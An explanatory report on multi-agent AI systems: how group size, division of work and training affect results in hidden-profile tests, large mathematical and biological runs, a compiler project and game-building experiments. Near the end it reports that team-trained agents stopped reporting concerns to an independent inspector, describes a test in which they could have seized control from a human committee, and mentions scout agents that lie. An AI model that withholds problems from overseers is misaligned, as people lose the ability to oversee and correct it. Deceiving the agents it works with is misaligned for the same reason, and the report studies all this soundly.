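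For example, suppose four people must hire either Ann or Bob. Ann has four strengths, but each person knows about a different one. Bob has two, and everyone knows about both. If the strengths are equally important, Ann is the better candidate, but each person sees one reason to hire her and two to hire Bob. If they voted before discussing the candidates, they would all choose Bob, and adding a thousand voters with the same partial information wouldn't change the result.

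Discussion can solve the problem, but shared facts are more likely to come up. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. Each of Bob's strengths has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>) of coming up because four people know it, while each of Ann's has only a 30% chance because one person knows it. After the discussion, members know an average of about 1.9 of Ann's strengths and still know both of Bob's. People may also doubt a fact that only one person has heard, or keep quiet once everyone else seems to agree.

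Anthropic ran a hidden-profile test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, with 400 trials per model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, so they mostly followed the misleading evidence they held in common. Anthropic reports that the failures resembled those of human groups.

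Anthropic didn't compare its groups with agents working separately on the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did, by having five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four options, with a set of facts divided among them. A debate scored 18.2%, while a vote over 30 separate answers scored 1.0% with nearly as many tokens. Communication therefore seems to have added about 17 points.

However, the agents did even better when they received messages about unrelated problems, scoring 24.8%, which is about what random guessing would give. In a real debate, agents who shared a wrong answer with all four colleagues abandoned it only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. The irrelevant messages apparently helped by disrupting a false consensus. All five agents disclosed all of their private facts in only 6% of the debates, so a group can beat a vote on a hidden profile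 without pooling its evidence well. Disrupting the consensus is a less likely explanation for Mythos 5's score of 85%, because picking at random between two options would have given only 50%.

Even a group that pools its facts perfectly only matches an agent that had all of them from the start. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, the agent with all the facts scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used. A developer who already has all the facts is usually better off giving them to one agent, provided it can read that much text reliably. On a long project this often isn't possible, because the agents discover many of the important facts as they work.

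## Do more agents solve harder problems, or only solve the same problems sooner?

More agents can do either, depending on the size of the group. Going from one agent to about ten can produce results that a lone agent doesn't reach even with extra time, at least when a program can score the work. Going from ten to a hundred seems mostly to save time and sometimes makes the result worse. The evidence about thousands of agents comes mainly from large projects that nobody repeated with fewer agents.

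The difference shows up on a graph of score against time. Let *S*<sub>N</sub>(*t*) be the score that *N* agents reach after time *t*. If extra agents only save time, then

$$S_N(t) = S_1(ct)$$

for some speedup *c*. A lone agent eventually gets the same score, but takes *c* times as long. If the group can solve harder problems, its score levels off at a higher value than the lone agent's.

### From ten agents to a hundred

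Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September, includes tests of groups of agents of different sizes. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and gains beyond that were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

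So for groups of ten or more, adding agents mainly produced the same results sooner, and it may have used more computing. A hundred agents working for two hours use 200 agent-hours, the same as ten agents working for 20 hours. If the ten agents catch up in less than 20 hours, they use less computing. But the groups that caught up had ten or 30 agents, so this isn't evidence that a lone agent would have caught up too.

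Naam classifies returns to extra agents by how fast they shrink. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points. With sub-logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the one before, as in the Opus 5.5 tests. He argues that the clearest evidence on larger teams fits these two patterns, and concludes that more agents are useful for speed but much less useful for solving harder problems.

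One problem with this argument is that many tests have a maximum score. A group that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most five points, however capable it becomes, so its curve has to flatten. A better test of Naam's conclusion would use problems that the smaller groups can't solve at all.

A group's advantage over a lone agent can reverse when the deadline is very short. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on one in the Opus 5.5 card. A lone agent and an organisation, in which a "CEO" agent led up to eight hired specialists, each got 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a topic. The specialists could search, post on a message board and save results to an archive. When time ran out, the CEO could no longer use the specialists and wrote the report from what they had left behind, with no time limit.

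The organisation did worse than the lone agent only at 3 minutes, when it presumably spent much of its time deciding whom to hire. It also gained more from each extra minute. However, eight specialists can use about eight times as much computing per minute as one agent, so the experiment shows what a customer in a hurry could gain, but not whether the organisation would win with the same total computing.

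### Results that a lone agent doesn't reach

On 17 September 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, reported stronger evidence for teams. According to Understanding AI's account of their paper, they compared several kinds of team with individual agents, and the teams scored higher on some benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way.

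If the lone agents really had stopped improving, speed can't explain these results. Understanding AI calls it an open question whether the results generalise beyond a few examples. It also matters whether the teams are compared with one agent given a long time or with the best attempt from many agents that each start fresh, because an agent that goes down a wrong path early may stay on it for days.

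Wang and colleagues made the comparison with fresh starts. Their hardest task for lone agents was to formalise the proof of Carleson's theorem, a difficult result in mathematical analysis, so that a computer could check it. Scores again run from 0 to 100 after 12 hours of work:

| Arrangement | Agents used | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 3.5 |
| Best of 100 separate agents | 100 | 19.0 |
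| One team of ten | 10 | 23.2 |
| Best of ten teams of ten | 100 | 54.8 |

An average team of ten did better than the best of 100 separate agents, with a tenth of the computing. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a task needs three discoveries, each of which builds on the previous one, and an agent has a 20% chance of making each discovery before it gets stuck. A lone agent then finishes 0.8% of the time (0.2<sup>3</sup>). With 100 separate agents, the chance that at least one finishes is

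$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 55\%.$$

Now let ten agents post every discovery on a forum. At each stage, only one of them has to succeed for all ten to move on. The team finishes with probability

$$\left(1 - 0.8^{10}\right)^3 \approx 71\%.$$

The team does better because one agent can make the first discovery and another can make the second. The first ten agents would greatly increase the team's chance of finishing. With 30 agents that chance is already above 99%, so another 70 would add very little.

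The model also shows why it's hard to tell whether a team is more capable than a lone agent or only faster. If the 20% is the chance of a discovery in one day, and the agent can try again the next day, a lone agent will eventually finish and the team only saves time. If an agent that fails is stuck for good, the team solves a problem that a lone agent probably never would. If any of the discoveries is beyond every copy of the AI model, the team fails however large it is.

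Real agents do seem to get stuck. On the machine-learning task Graph Node Classification, a lone agent gained almost nothing from a second six hours, but Wang and colleagues found that using the same agent-hours to run two agents for six hours added 5.4 points. They didn't report a similar test for the Carleson task, so a lone agent might have kept improving there after 12 hours, though it would have had to improve a lot from 3.5.

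How much teams help also depends on how hard the task is for the model. When Wang and colleagues switched to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, teams gained little on the tasks that were easy for it because separate agents soon reached the top score. Teams still did clearly better than separate agents on the tasks that remained hard.

Teams can also produce better work without being faster. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for robots that had to avoid each other. Three agents working separately were quickest, with a median time of about four and a half minutes. A coordinating team took about seven minutes, roughly as long as a single agent, but found the best plans. On a larger version with two floors and a team of six, the single agent struggled with the size of the problem.

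On some tasks, a team seems to have no advantage over a single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a three-role team on 134 simulated household tasks, after searching for better instructions for each. When both could make the same number of model calls, the team finished about two more tasks, a difference well within chance. When the team got two to three times as much computing as the single agent, both finished 73.9% of the tasks.

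### Why one big team can do worse

Wang and colleagues saw all four scores fall between 64 and 100 agents. Each fall is weak evidence on its own, because they tested so few teams of this size that luck could explain it. If size made no difference, all four scores would fall by chance about one time in 16.

The comparison with several smaller teams is more informative. When the same 100 agents worked as ten separate teams, the best team outscored the single large one on every task, by between 8% and 30%. Wang and colleagues explain this with the same bell-curve arithmetic as the consulting firm that picks the best of its analysts' proposals. If teams of *k* agents have an average score of μ<sub>k</sub> and a standard deviation of σ<sub>k</sub>, a developer with *B* agents can run *B*/*k* teams and keep the best result. Its expected score is

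$$\mu_k + \sigma_k\, a_{B/k}$$

where *a*<sub>n</sub> is the expected highest value among *n* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

On Graph Node Classification, lone agents average 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten average 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives:

- 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7 for the best of 100 separate agents
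- 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1 for the best of ten teams

A developer would need about 1,700 separate agents to reach 92.1. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it can't benefit from picking the best and would have to average 92.1 to match the separate agents. The formula correctly predicts whether teams of ten or separate agents do better on 9 of the 12 tasks. It is less accurate where scores are far from a bell curve, for example because many agents hit the same ceiling.

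Teams of ten weren't best on every task. Two teams of 50 both got the maximum score on Graph Node Classification. The advantage of several teams also depends on having a program that can identify the best result, and a company that wants a business strategy has no such program.

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), an experiment from NTT Research and Harvard, suggests another reason why large groups can do worse. Each agent saw a small piece of a hidden flag and tried to identify the country. In the main version, agents talked in pairs and could each remember at most eight messages. The agents all ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The average share of agents that ended up with the right country was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger groups.

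In one game, each agent saw a piece of a hidden flag, which was France's. The French flag has blue, white and red vertical stripes and Peru's has red, white and red ones, so an agent that sees only white next to red can't tell them apart. Four agents together had too little decisive evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split into a French camp and a Peruvian camp. Adding agents meant that more of them saw the blue stripe, but also that more had a piece that fitted Peru, and those agents could keep confirming each other's mistake.

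Small groups more often agreed on a wrong answer, while large groups more often split between the truth and a plausible rival. A group that splits can still be useful to someone who needs a single answer. If the correct answer is France, and 60% of the agents say France while 40% say Peru, the game scores the group at 60%, but a majority vote would be right. So large groups' final decisions may suffer less than the drop in accuracy above 16 agents suggests.

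How agents treat each other's reports also matters. In a version where every agent saw everyone's current answer, changing the instructions on how to weigh those answers raised the score from 54% to 81%. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions from their toy model about the swarms that companies use. There is no reason to think that 16 is the best group size for other tasks, and agents that can run a decisive test don't have to rely on what their neighbours think.

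### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, found by agents running an unreleased model.

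OpenAI set the agents to work on several famous open problems on 1 September. It divided the agents into groups that could only communicate internally, and told some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. It also gave the agents some problems it considered easier, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI's researchers.

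The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model when one became available. The successful group ran around 10,000 agents at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first launch.

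We therefore can't tell how much the number of agents mattered. People chose which problem to concentrate on, a group of 100 had already solved a related problem, and the model improved during the run. OpenAI also can't rule out that anonymised data from two mathematicians who used its products for related work had helped improve its models.

Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI hadn't checked because such runs are expensive. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra,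 OpenAI's best released model. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million at that price. Running a tenth of the agents for the same time would cost around $650,000. But one failure would be weak evidence that the smaller group couldn't solve the problem, since it might have been unlucky.

Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant that one copy of the model would have found the proof eventually. It might have taken a very long time. If the work really needs 130 billion tokens and each agent writes 40 tokens a second, the time required would be:

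- about 103 years for one agent
- about a year for 100 agents
- about 38 days for 1,000 agents
- just under four days for 10,000 agents

A smaller group might need fewer tokens because it would duplicate less work. But a lone agent would also have to keep a century of work organised without getting stuck. So Brown could be right that the model's ability was the main cause, while the number of agents still determined whether the proof would arrive within a human lifetime.

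The agents also worked alone most of the time. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. The messages could still have been important, since one containing the key idea could keep thousands of agents from pursuing a dead end.

The proof, written up in a 166-page paper, is probably correct. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into the proof checker Lean, and Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that Lean confirmed it. Lean can rule out errors in the reasoning, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the problem as resolved.

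Mathematicians may still disagree about whether this was the problem they cared about. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force pushes it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, allows this in its official wording. But according to Scientific American, many experts imagine the problem without such a force, and it isn't clear whether the proof can work without one. That harder version may therefore still be open, and it would be a useful test for comparing groups of agents of different sizes.

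### Thousands of agents for half an hour

The work was much easier to divide in a study of mouse brain cells that OpenAI carried out with PerturbAI and Scripps Research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that the data covered millions of cells in which researchers had disrupted different genes. Each agent took one genetic change, looked at how the cells responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The system then combined the findings into one atlas.

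The agents finished in 32 minutes. The researchers estimated that people working through the changes one at a time would need several months to a year. One finding concerned *DCTN1*, a gene associated with Perry syndrome, a rare disease that can cause symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting it increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier research in which problems moving cholesterol inside cells led the cells to make more of it.

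OpenAI also compared the group with one agent. Given the largest workload, the lone agent cited 11 references, while the group cited more than 700. Experts who didn't know which system had written each report preferred the group's reports 75% of the time.

The expert preference is better evidence than the number of references, because an agent can cite many papers and still misread them. But neither result shows that thousands of agents could understand something that one couldn't. The lone agent had to handle a huge workload in a single run, probably with far less computing in total. A fairer comparison would have one agent study the first gene, save its report, clear its memory and start the next. If 2,000 agents had each used the full 32 minutes, one agent would need about six weeks to do the same work this way. Its reports on individual genes should be about as good, since the agents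 mostly worked on separate questions.

Combining the reports might reveal something that no single report shows, such as a pattern across many genes. Tom's Guide describes an unexpected difference between two genes, *Tsc1* and *Tsc2*, that normally work together. A lone agent with all the saved reports could look for such patterns too. The findings are only leads that scientists still have to test, and half an hour of analysis could produce enough of them for years of laboratory work.

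### When speed amounts to capability

A customer with a deadline may not care whether a group is more capable or only faster. If hackers will exploit a software flaw within two hours, a group that can repair it in one hour is useful, but a lone agent that needs three days isn't. In the Opus 5.5 tests, 100 agents could do things in two hours that ten agents would have needed longer to do.

Time savings can also add up over a chain of experiments. Suppose a laboratory needs the result of each experiment to design the next. If an experiment takes 10 days to run and the analysis and planning take 20, the laboratory completes 12 experiments in a year. If a group of agents cuts the analysis and planning to one day, the laboratory completes 33. It could then make a discovery that depends on the twentieth experiment within the year, even if the agents are no better at any single step than the people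 they replaced.

The agents did their part 20 times as fast, but the laboratory was only 2.7 times as fast, because each experiment still took 10 days. Even instant analysis couldn't make the laboratory more than three times as fast. Further progress would need shorter experiments, or better judgement about which ones to run. If the experiments don't depend on each other, the laboratory can run many at once, but then it needs more equipment as well as more agents.

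The same reasoning applies to AI research. If a group of agents only works faster, how much the next model benefits depends on how many experiments need the results of earlier ones and how many the available chips can run at once.

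## What happens when agents depend on one another's work?

Agents that work on the same project can fix the same fault twice, undo each other's changes or build parts that don't fit together. Adding more agents makes these problems worse, as Brooks warned about software teams. Giving the agents job titles has done little to solve them, but dividing the work differently has helped much more. Developers have begun to train agents to cooperate, but the largest published attempt mainly made groups faster.

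### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Searching software for security flaws is loosely connected work, because an agent that misses one flaw doesn't stop another agent from finding the next. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all of them shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared them with its usual method, which points separate agents at assigned parts of the code. With its Mythos Preview model, the results were:

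| | Coordinating agents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable at finding flaws in the projects' core directories, where the separate agents were told to look. The coordinating agents found roughly 133 flaws there, or about 5 per million tokens. They look three times as efficient as the separate agents when all flaws are counted, but about half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories.

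Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to look. The separate agents didn't have the same freedom, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the forum added. The agents in the group did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. A better test would let 45 separate agents search anywhere and then remove duplicate findings.

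Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary, because the group and the separate agents found only 12 of the same flaws. But the separate agents found only 21 flaws in total, so running both methods would have added just nine to the group's 266.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remained. If the group found 12 of 21 flaws in a sample from the core code, the 133 it found there may be about 57% of those that such agents can find, for a total of about 230. That estimate is probably too low, because both methods are likely to find the easiest flaws first. The group was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate during its long run, as one would expect with so many left.

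### Eighty agents building one game

When agents write a single program together, their work is more closely connected. Suppose one part sends distances in metres and another reads them as feet. Two agents notice the mismatch at the same time. One changes the sender to feet and the other changes the receiver to metres. Either change alone would have fixed the program, but after both, the two parts still use different units.

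*Local Work, Global Progress* analyses this problem mathematically. In its simplest protocol, a coordinator tests every proposed change against the current version, then accepts a set of changes to parts that can't affect each other. If every part affects every other, the coordinator can accept only one change per round, however many agents are working. It can accept more if it also tests changes in combination. Testing combinations cut a team's search time by about 30% in an experiment on planning routes for robots. The agents also needed to know about collisions with robots that other agents controlled, and a team of three rarely avoided collisions without this information.

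Testing can't help a group of agents when the only improvement requires changing two parts at once. If two modules share an interface and a different agent works on each, either agent breaks the program by changing its side alone, so the coordinator rejects the change.

Anthropic's second August experiment shows how agents handle conflicting changes. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game for web browsers. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository. To change the main version of the game, an agent opened a pull request (a proposed change), which took effect when somebody merged it. Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that groups merged and how much the agents worked on the same code.

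Its measure of code sharing starts with the proportion of each file that other agents wrote. It then averages across an agent's files, with more weight on files where the agent wrote more of the code. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.18.$$

A score near zero means that an agent worked almost entirely in its own files.

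With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as groups grew. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. A small risk of conflict is enough to produce this pattern. If a change has a 2% chance of conflicting with the work of any one other agent, it has an 83% chance of avoiding all conflicts in a group of ten (0.98<sup>9</sup>), but only a 20% chance in a group of 80 (0.98<sup>79</sup>).

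Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent had written most of the code in its files. In the simple model, reducing the risk of conflict to 0.1% per agent would let 92% of changes through, even in a group of 80 agents. Only Sonnet 5 merged a large share of its changes while its agents worked on each other's code.

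It isn't clear that Sonnet 5's way of working is better. Low code sharing may just mean that the agents divided the game into modules, which is a problem only if the parts don't fit together. We can't judge this from the finished games, because they were bad with every model. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. So the experiment shows that newer models interfere with each other's work less, but not that their cooperation produces a better game than one agent could build.

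Anthropic also varied how it told the agents to organise, but this made little difference. Some groups were told only to form teams and work together. Others had prescribed teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In a third version, one agent was the chief executive and assigned the others' work.

Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which probably explains why the roles didn't help. A chief executive that runs on the same model as its staff has the same taste, and a play-tester that can't tell when a game is confusing has nothing useful to report. Giving an agent a job title also doesn't let it see what 79 others are changing at that moment.

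### Sixteen agents building a compiler

Changing how agents divided the work made a much bigger difference in a project that InfoQ (2026) covered in February. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

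The agents coordinated through files in a shared repository, without an orchestrator or message board. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file that named it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. The agent then did the work, combined it with the others' latest changes, uploaded the result and deleted the task file. A fresh session then started on the next task. Changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

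This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could fix a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, which was effectively one huge test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents no longer helped.

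Carlini solved this with GCC, a reliable, established compiler. Each agent compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled those files correctly. If it didn't, the agent compiled more files with GCC until it had narrowed down the source of the fault. The agents found different bugs because each had a different selection of files.

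A rough calculation shows how much this can help. If there are 40 bugs left and each of 16 agents lands on one at random, the expected number of different bugs they find is

$$40\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^{16}\right) \approx 13.$$

Before the change, they would all have found the same bug. With only five bugs left, though, 16 agents can fix at most five, so most of them are redundant again. Some bugs also appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took another technique.

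The method depended on having a finished compiler to compare with. A team building something new usually has no working version that can stand in for the unfinished parts. Carlini, not the agents, devised the method, and he says most of his effort went into the tests and other feedback that the agents used to work out how to make progress.

The compiler also has serious limitations. Even with all optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off, and it needs GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. New features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a working compiler but not one that could handle large real programs, so the model's ability mattered as well as the number of agents.

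### Bureaucracy and other failures

Agents can also spend too much time organising. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a trial in which researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a civilisation in the game. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of fertiliser on one block of wheat. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the group abandoned many of its ambitious plans.

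That is an anecdote from a single game. The appointment used 44 of the group's 9,000 agent-minutes, or about 0.5%, so it can't explain by itself why the civilisation didn't thrive. The researchers said it reminded them of working with coding agents, though.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures more systematically. Six experts examined how seven multi-agent systems handled more than 200 tasks, and the study identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) gives examples of each:

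- System design: agents depart from their task or role, or have no rule that tells them when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents: a conversation restarts or drifts off the task, or an agent ignores what another has told it.
- Verification: agents check the results badly or not at all.

These categories classify what went wrong, but they don't show whether a single agent would have done better, since a lone agent can also drift off a task or fail to check its work. The failures also depend on how the agents are connected. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents in a shared process can lose the conversation history, restart the conversation or repeat steps, but these failures don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Separate agents can fail in other ways, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

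Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models would not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that even capable individuals can fail catastrophically in a badly structured organisation. The compiler project supports this, since the same agents were stuck until the work was divided differently. The game experiment partly contradicts it, because changing the model largely fixed the merging problem while changing the organisation did little. Cemri and colleagues studied much older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so some of the failures they saw may now be less common.

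Agents also depend on what others tell them. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the liar by comparing them. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

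Making agents more suspicious isn't a complete solution. In a hidden-profile task, the one agent with the decisive fact may look just like a liar, because it contradicts what everyone else believes. People deal with this partly through reputation and cross-examination, but Anthropic notes that agents don't yet have equivalents.

### Training agents to cooperate

Most models learned to solve problems alone, so some of these failures may come from a lack of practice. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop writing detailed instructions about who does what, because models would learn in training to decide how many agents to start and how to divide a task. It compared these instructions to "think step by step", a prompt that developers no longer needed once training had taught models to reason.

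Epoch AI also expected the benefits to be large. One of its examples was Anthropic's research tool, in which a lead agent and its helpers scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. They also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing. Epoch AI acknowledged that the cost would put off some customers, and that large gains would come only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context, but it thought most economically relevant tasks were like this.

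The forecast about training has held up well so far. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown said in interviews that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve goals together. He called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams without being told to. Brown credited the progress mainly to more general and powerful models, so it isn't clear how much the special training contributed.

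*Avalon-M1* also trained the organisations it tested, which are led by a "CEO" agent. The CEO and its specialists are all copies of the same model. At the end of a task, the training algorithm gives the whole organisation one score and uses it to train the model on everything the members wrote, without estimating each member's contribution. A time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel.

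After training, an organisation with eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points over all 16. Two other models did worse in the same kind of organisation than alone, although this may only show that they weren't used to its tools. The researchers also compared the trained organisation with one agent that had to write as many tokens, and with eight separate agents whose answers went to a selector. Some of the scores were:

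| Task | One agent | Organisation | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Searching for obscure facts | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat one agent, a single agent given the same number of tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain. The eight separate agents averaged less than a point below the organisation overall. Cooperation helped most on professional work that agents could divide, and it didn't help on coding tasks, where changes are more likely to conflict.

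The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. The researchers estimate that it took about a third as long as the single agent with the same token budget, and just over half as long as the separate agents. On engineering and research problems that lasted up to 12 hours, organisations started slowly, as they had in the test with short deadlines. Those with two or four specialists overtook the lone agent after about 24 minutes but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead. An organisation with eight specialists finished slightly behind.

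Training also changed how the agents organised themselves. At first, every specialist in a typical software project reported to the CEO. Later, the CEO more often hired a lead engineer, who wrote much of the program while others tested and reviewed it. The share of organisations in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

This arrangement kept communication manageable. With one specialist, coordination took 12% of an organisation's working time. If every agent talked to every other and each link took the same share of an agent's time, coordination in a group of nine would take 96%. In practice, it took about 30%. Organisations with eight specialists still wrote only about 2.3 times as much code as those with one, although this comparison is a poor measure of code quality and leaves out the CEO's contribution.

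Agents trained on a team reward don't necessarily become more cooperative in general. Researchers tested *Avalon-M1* agents in a game where eight players chose between hunting a stag, which succeeded only if at least six took part, and hunting a hare for a smaller but guaranteed reward. During training, the share who chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents gave more and more weight to the risk that others wouldn't join in.

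The agents also became less likely to tell outsiders about problems. In one test, they could have taken control from a human committee, but none did at any stage of training. Early in training, every group reported at least one concern to an independent inspector, but later at most 7% of groups did. The researchers suspect this is because training never rewarded outside reporting, though they didn't test that explanation.

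Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *s3* that agents can learn to cooperate in ways that improve results. They point out that *Avalon-M1* didn't compare its organisations with agents trained to work alone on the same budget. Their own experiment made this comparison, using groups of four copies of a very small model. There were no leaders or roles, and each agent decided when to send or read messages. The whole group earned a reward if any member solved the task, with a small deduction for all the tokens the group used.

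In one task, each agent searched its own copy of a maze of rooms for an exit and could message the others about which branches to avoid. The trained groups cut repeated work by nearly half and succeeded up to 9.4 percentage points more often than the best of the same number of agents working separately.

In another task, each agent knew one number, and one of them had to collect all the numbers and list them in order. This gets harder as the group grows. If each number has a 90% chance of reaching a particular agent correctly, that agent gets all the numbers 73% of the time in a group of four, but only 21% of the time in a group of 16. Groups trained with four agents and then tested with eight still solved over 25 times as many of these problems as the best alternative. Agents working separately can't do this task at all, so the result mainly shows that agents can learn to communicate reliably.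 Jha and colleagues used much simpler tasks than writing software, where one agent can also damage another's work.

### Coordinating through shared objects

Agents can also coordinate by looking at what others have built. Researchers at MIT tested this in a virtual world called SwarmWorld. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, 200 agents gathered materials, built devices and wrote programs to control them. The devices had to keep working through droughts, storms and pollution. Nobody assigned roles, but some agents came to focus on exploring while others built or maintained the devices.

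The researchers compared several versions of this world. In one, agents could talk, teach, trade and edit each other's programs. In another, they couldn't communicate but could still copy programs from devices they found. For example, one agent copied a program that switched on at a humidity of 0.35, raised the threshold to 0.50 and ran the changed version on a new device to compare the two. In the most restricted shared world, agents couldn't communicate or copy programs and could only see physical changes, such as a new machine. In a further test, the researchers put each of 100 agents in its own separate world and took the best result on each measure.

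The researchers then removed all the agents and exposed the machines to a series of disasters. Even the most restricted shared world scored 0.0446 for how well its machines kept working, about 25% higher than the separate worlds' 0.0356. This score adds up the performance of every machine in a world, so it probably favours worlds with many builders. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) notes that separate agents remained competitive when the aim was to build the single best device.

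Most copying in SwarmWorld began when an agent saw an existing device rather than heard about one from another agent. Agents in the compiler project similarly learned what the others were doing from code, notes and claimed tasks. A shared object can replace a lot of conversation because every agent can see the current state of the work. But it doesn't prevent agents from all choosing the same next step, as they did with the Linux kernel.

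## Can many cheap agents replace experts?

Many cheap agents can replace an expert on tasks where each attempt has some chance of success and a reliable test picks out the successes. They can also do much of an expert's work if a skilled person divides it into simple pieces. So far they have done badly at open-ended research, where no such test exists.

### Three hundred attempts at one problem

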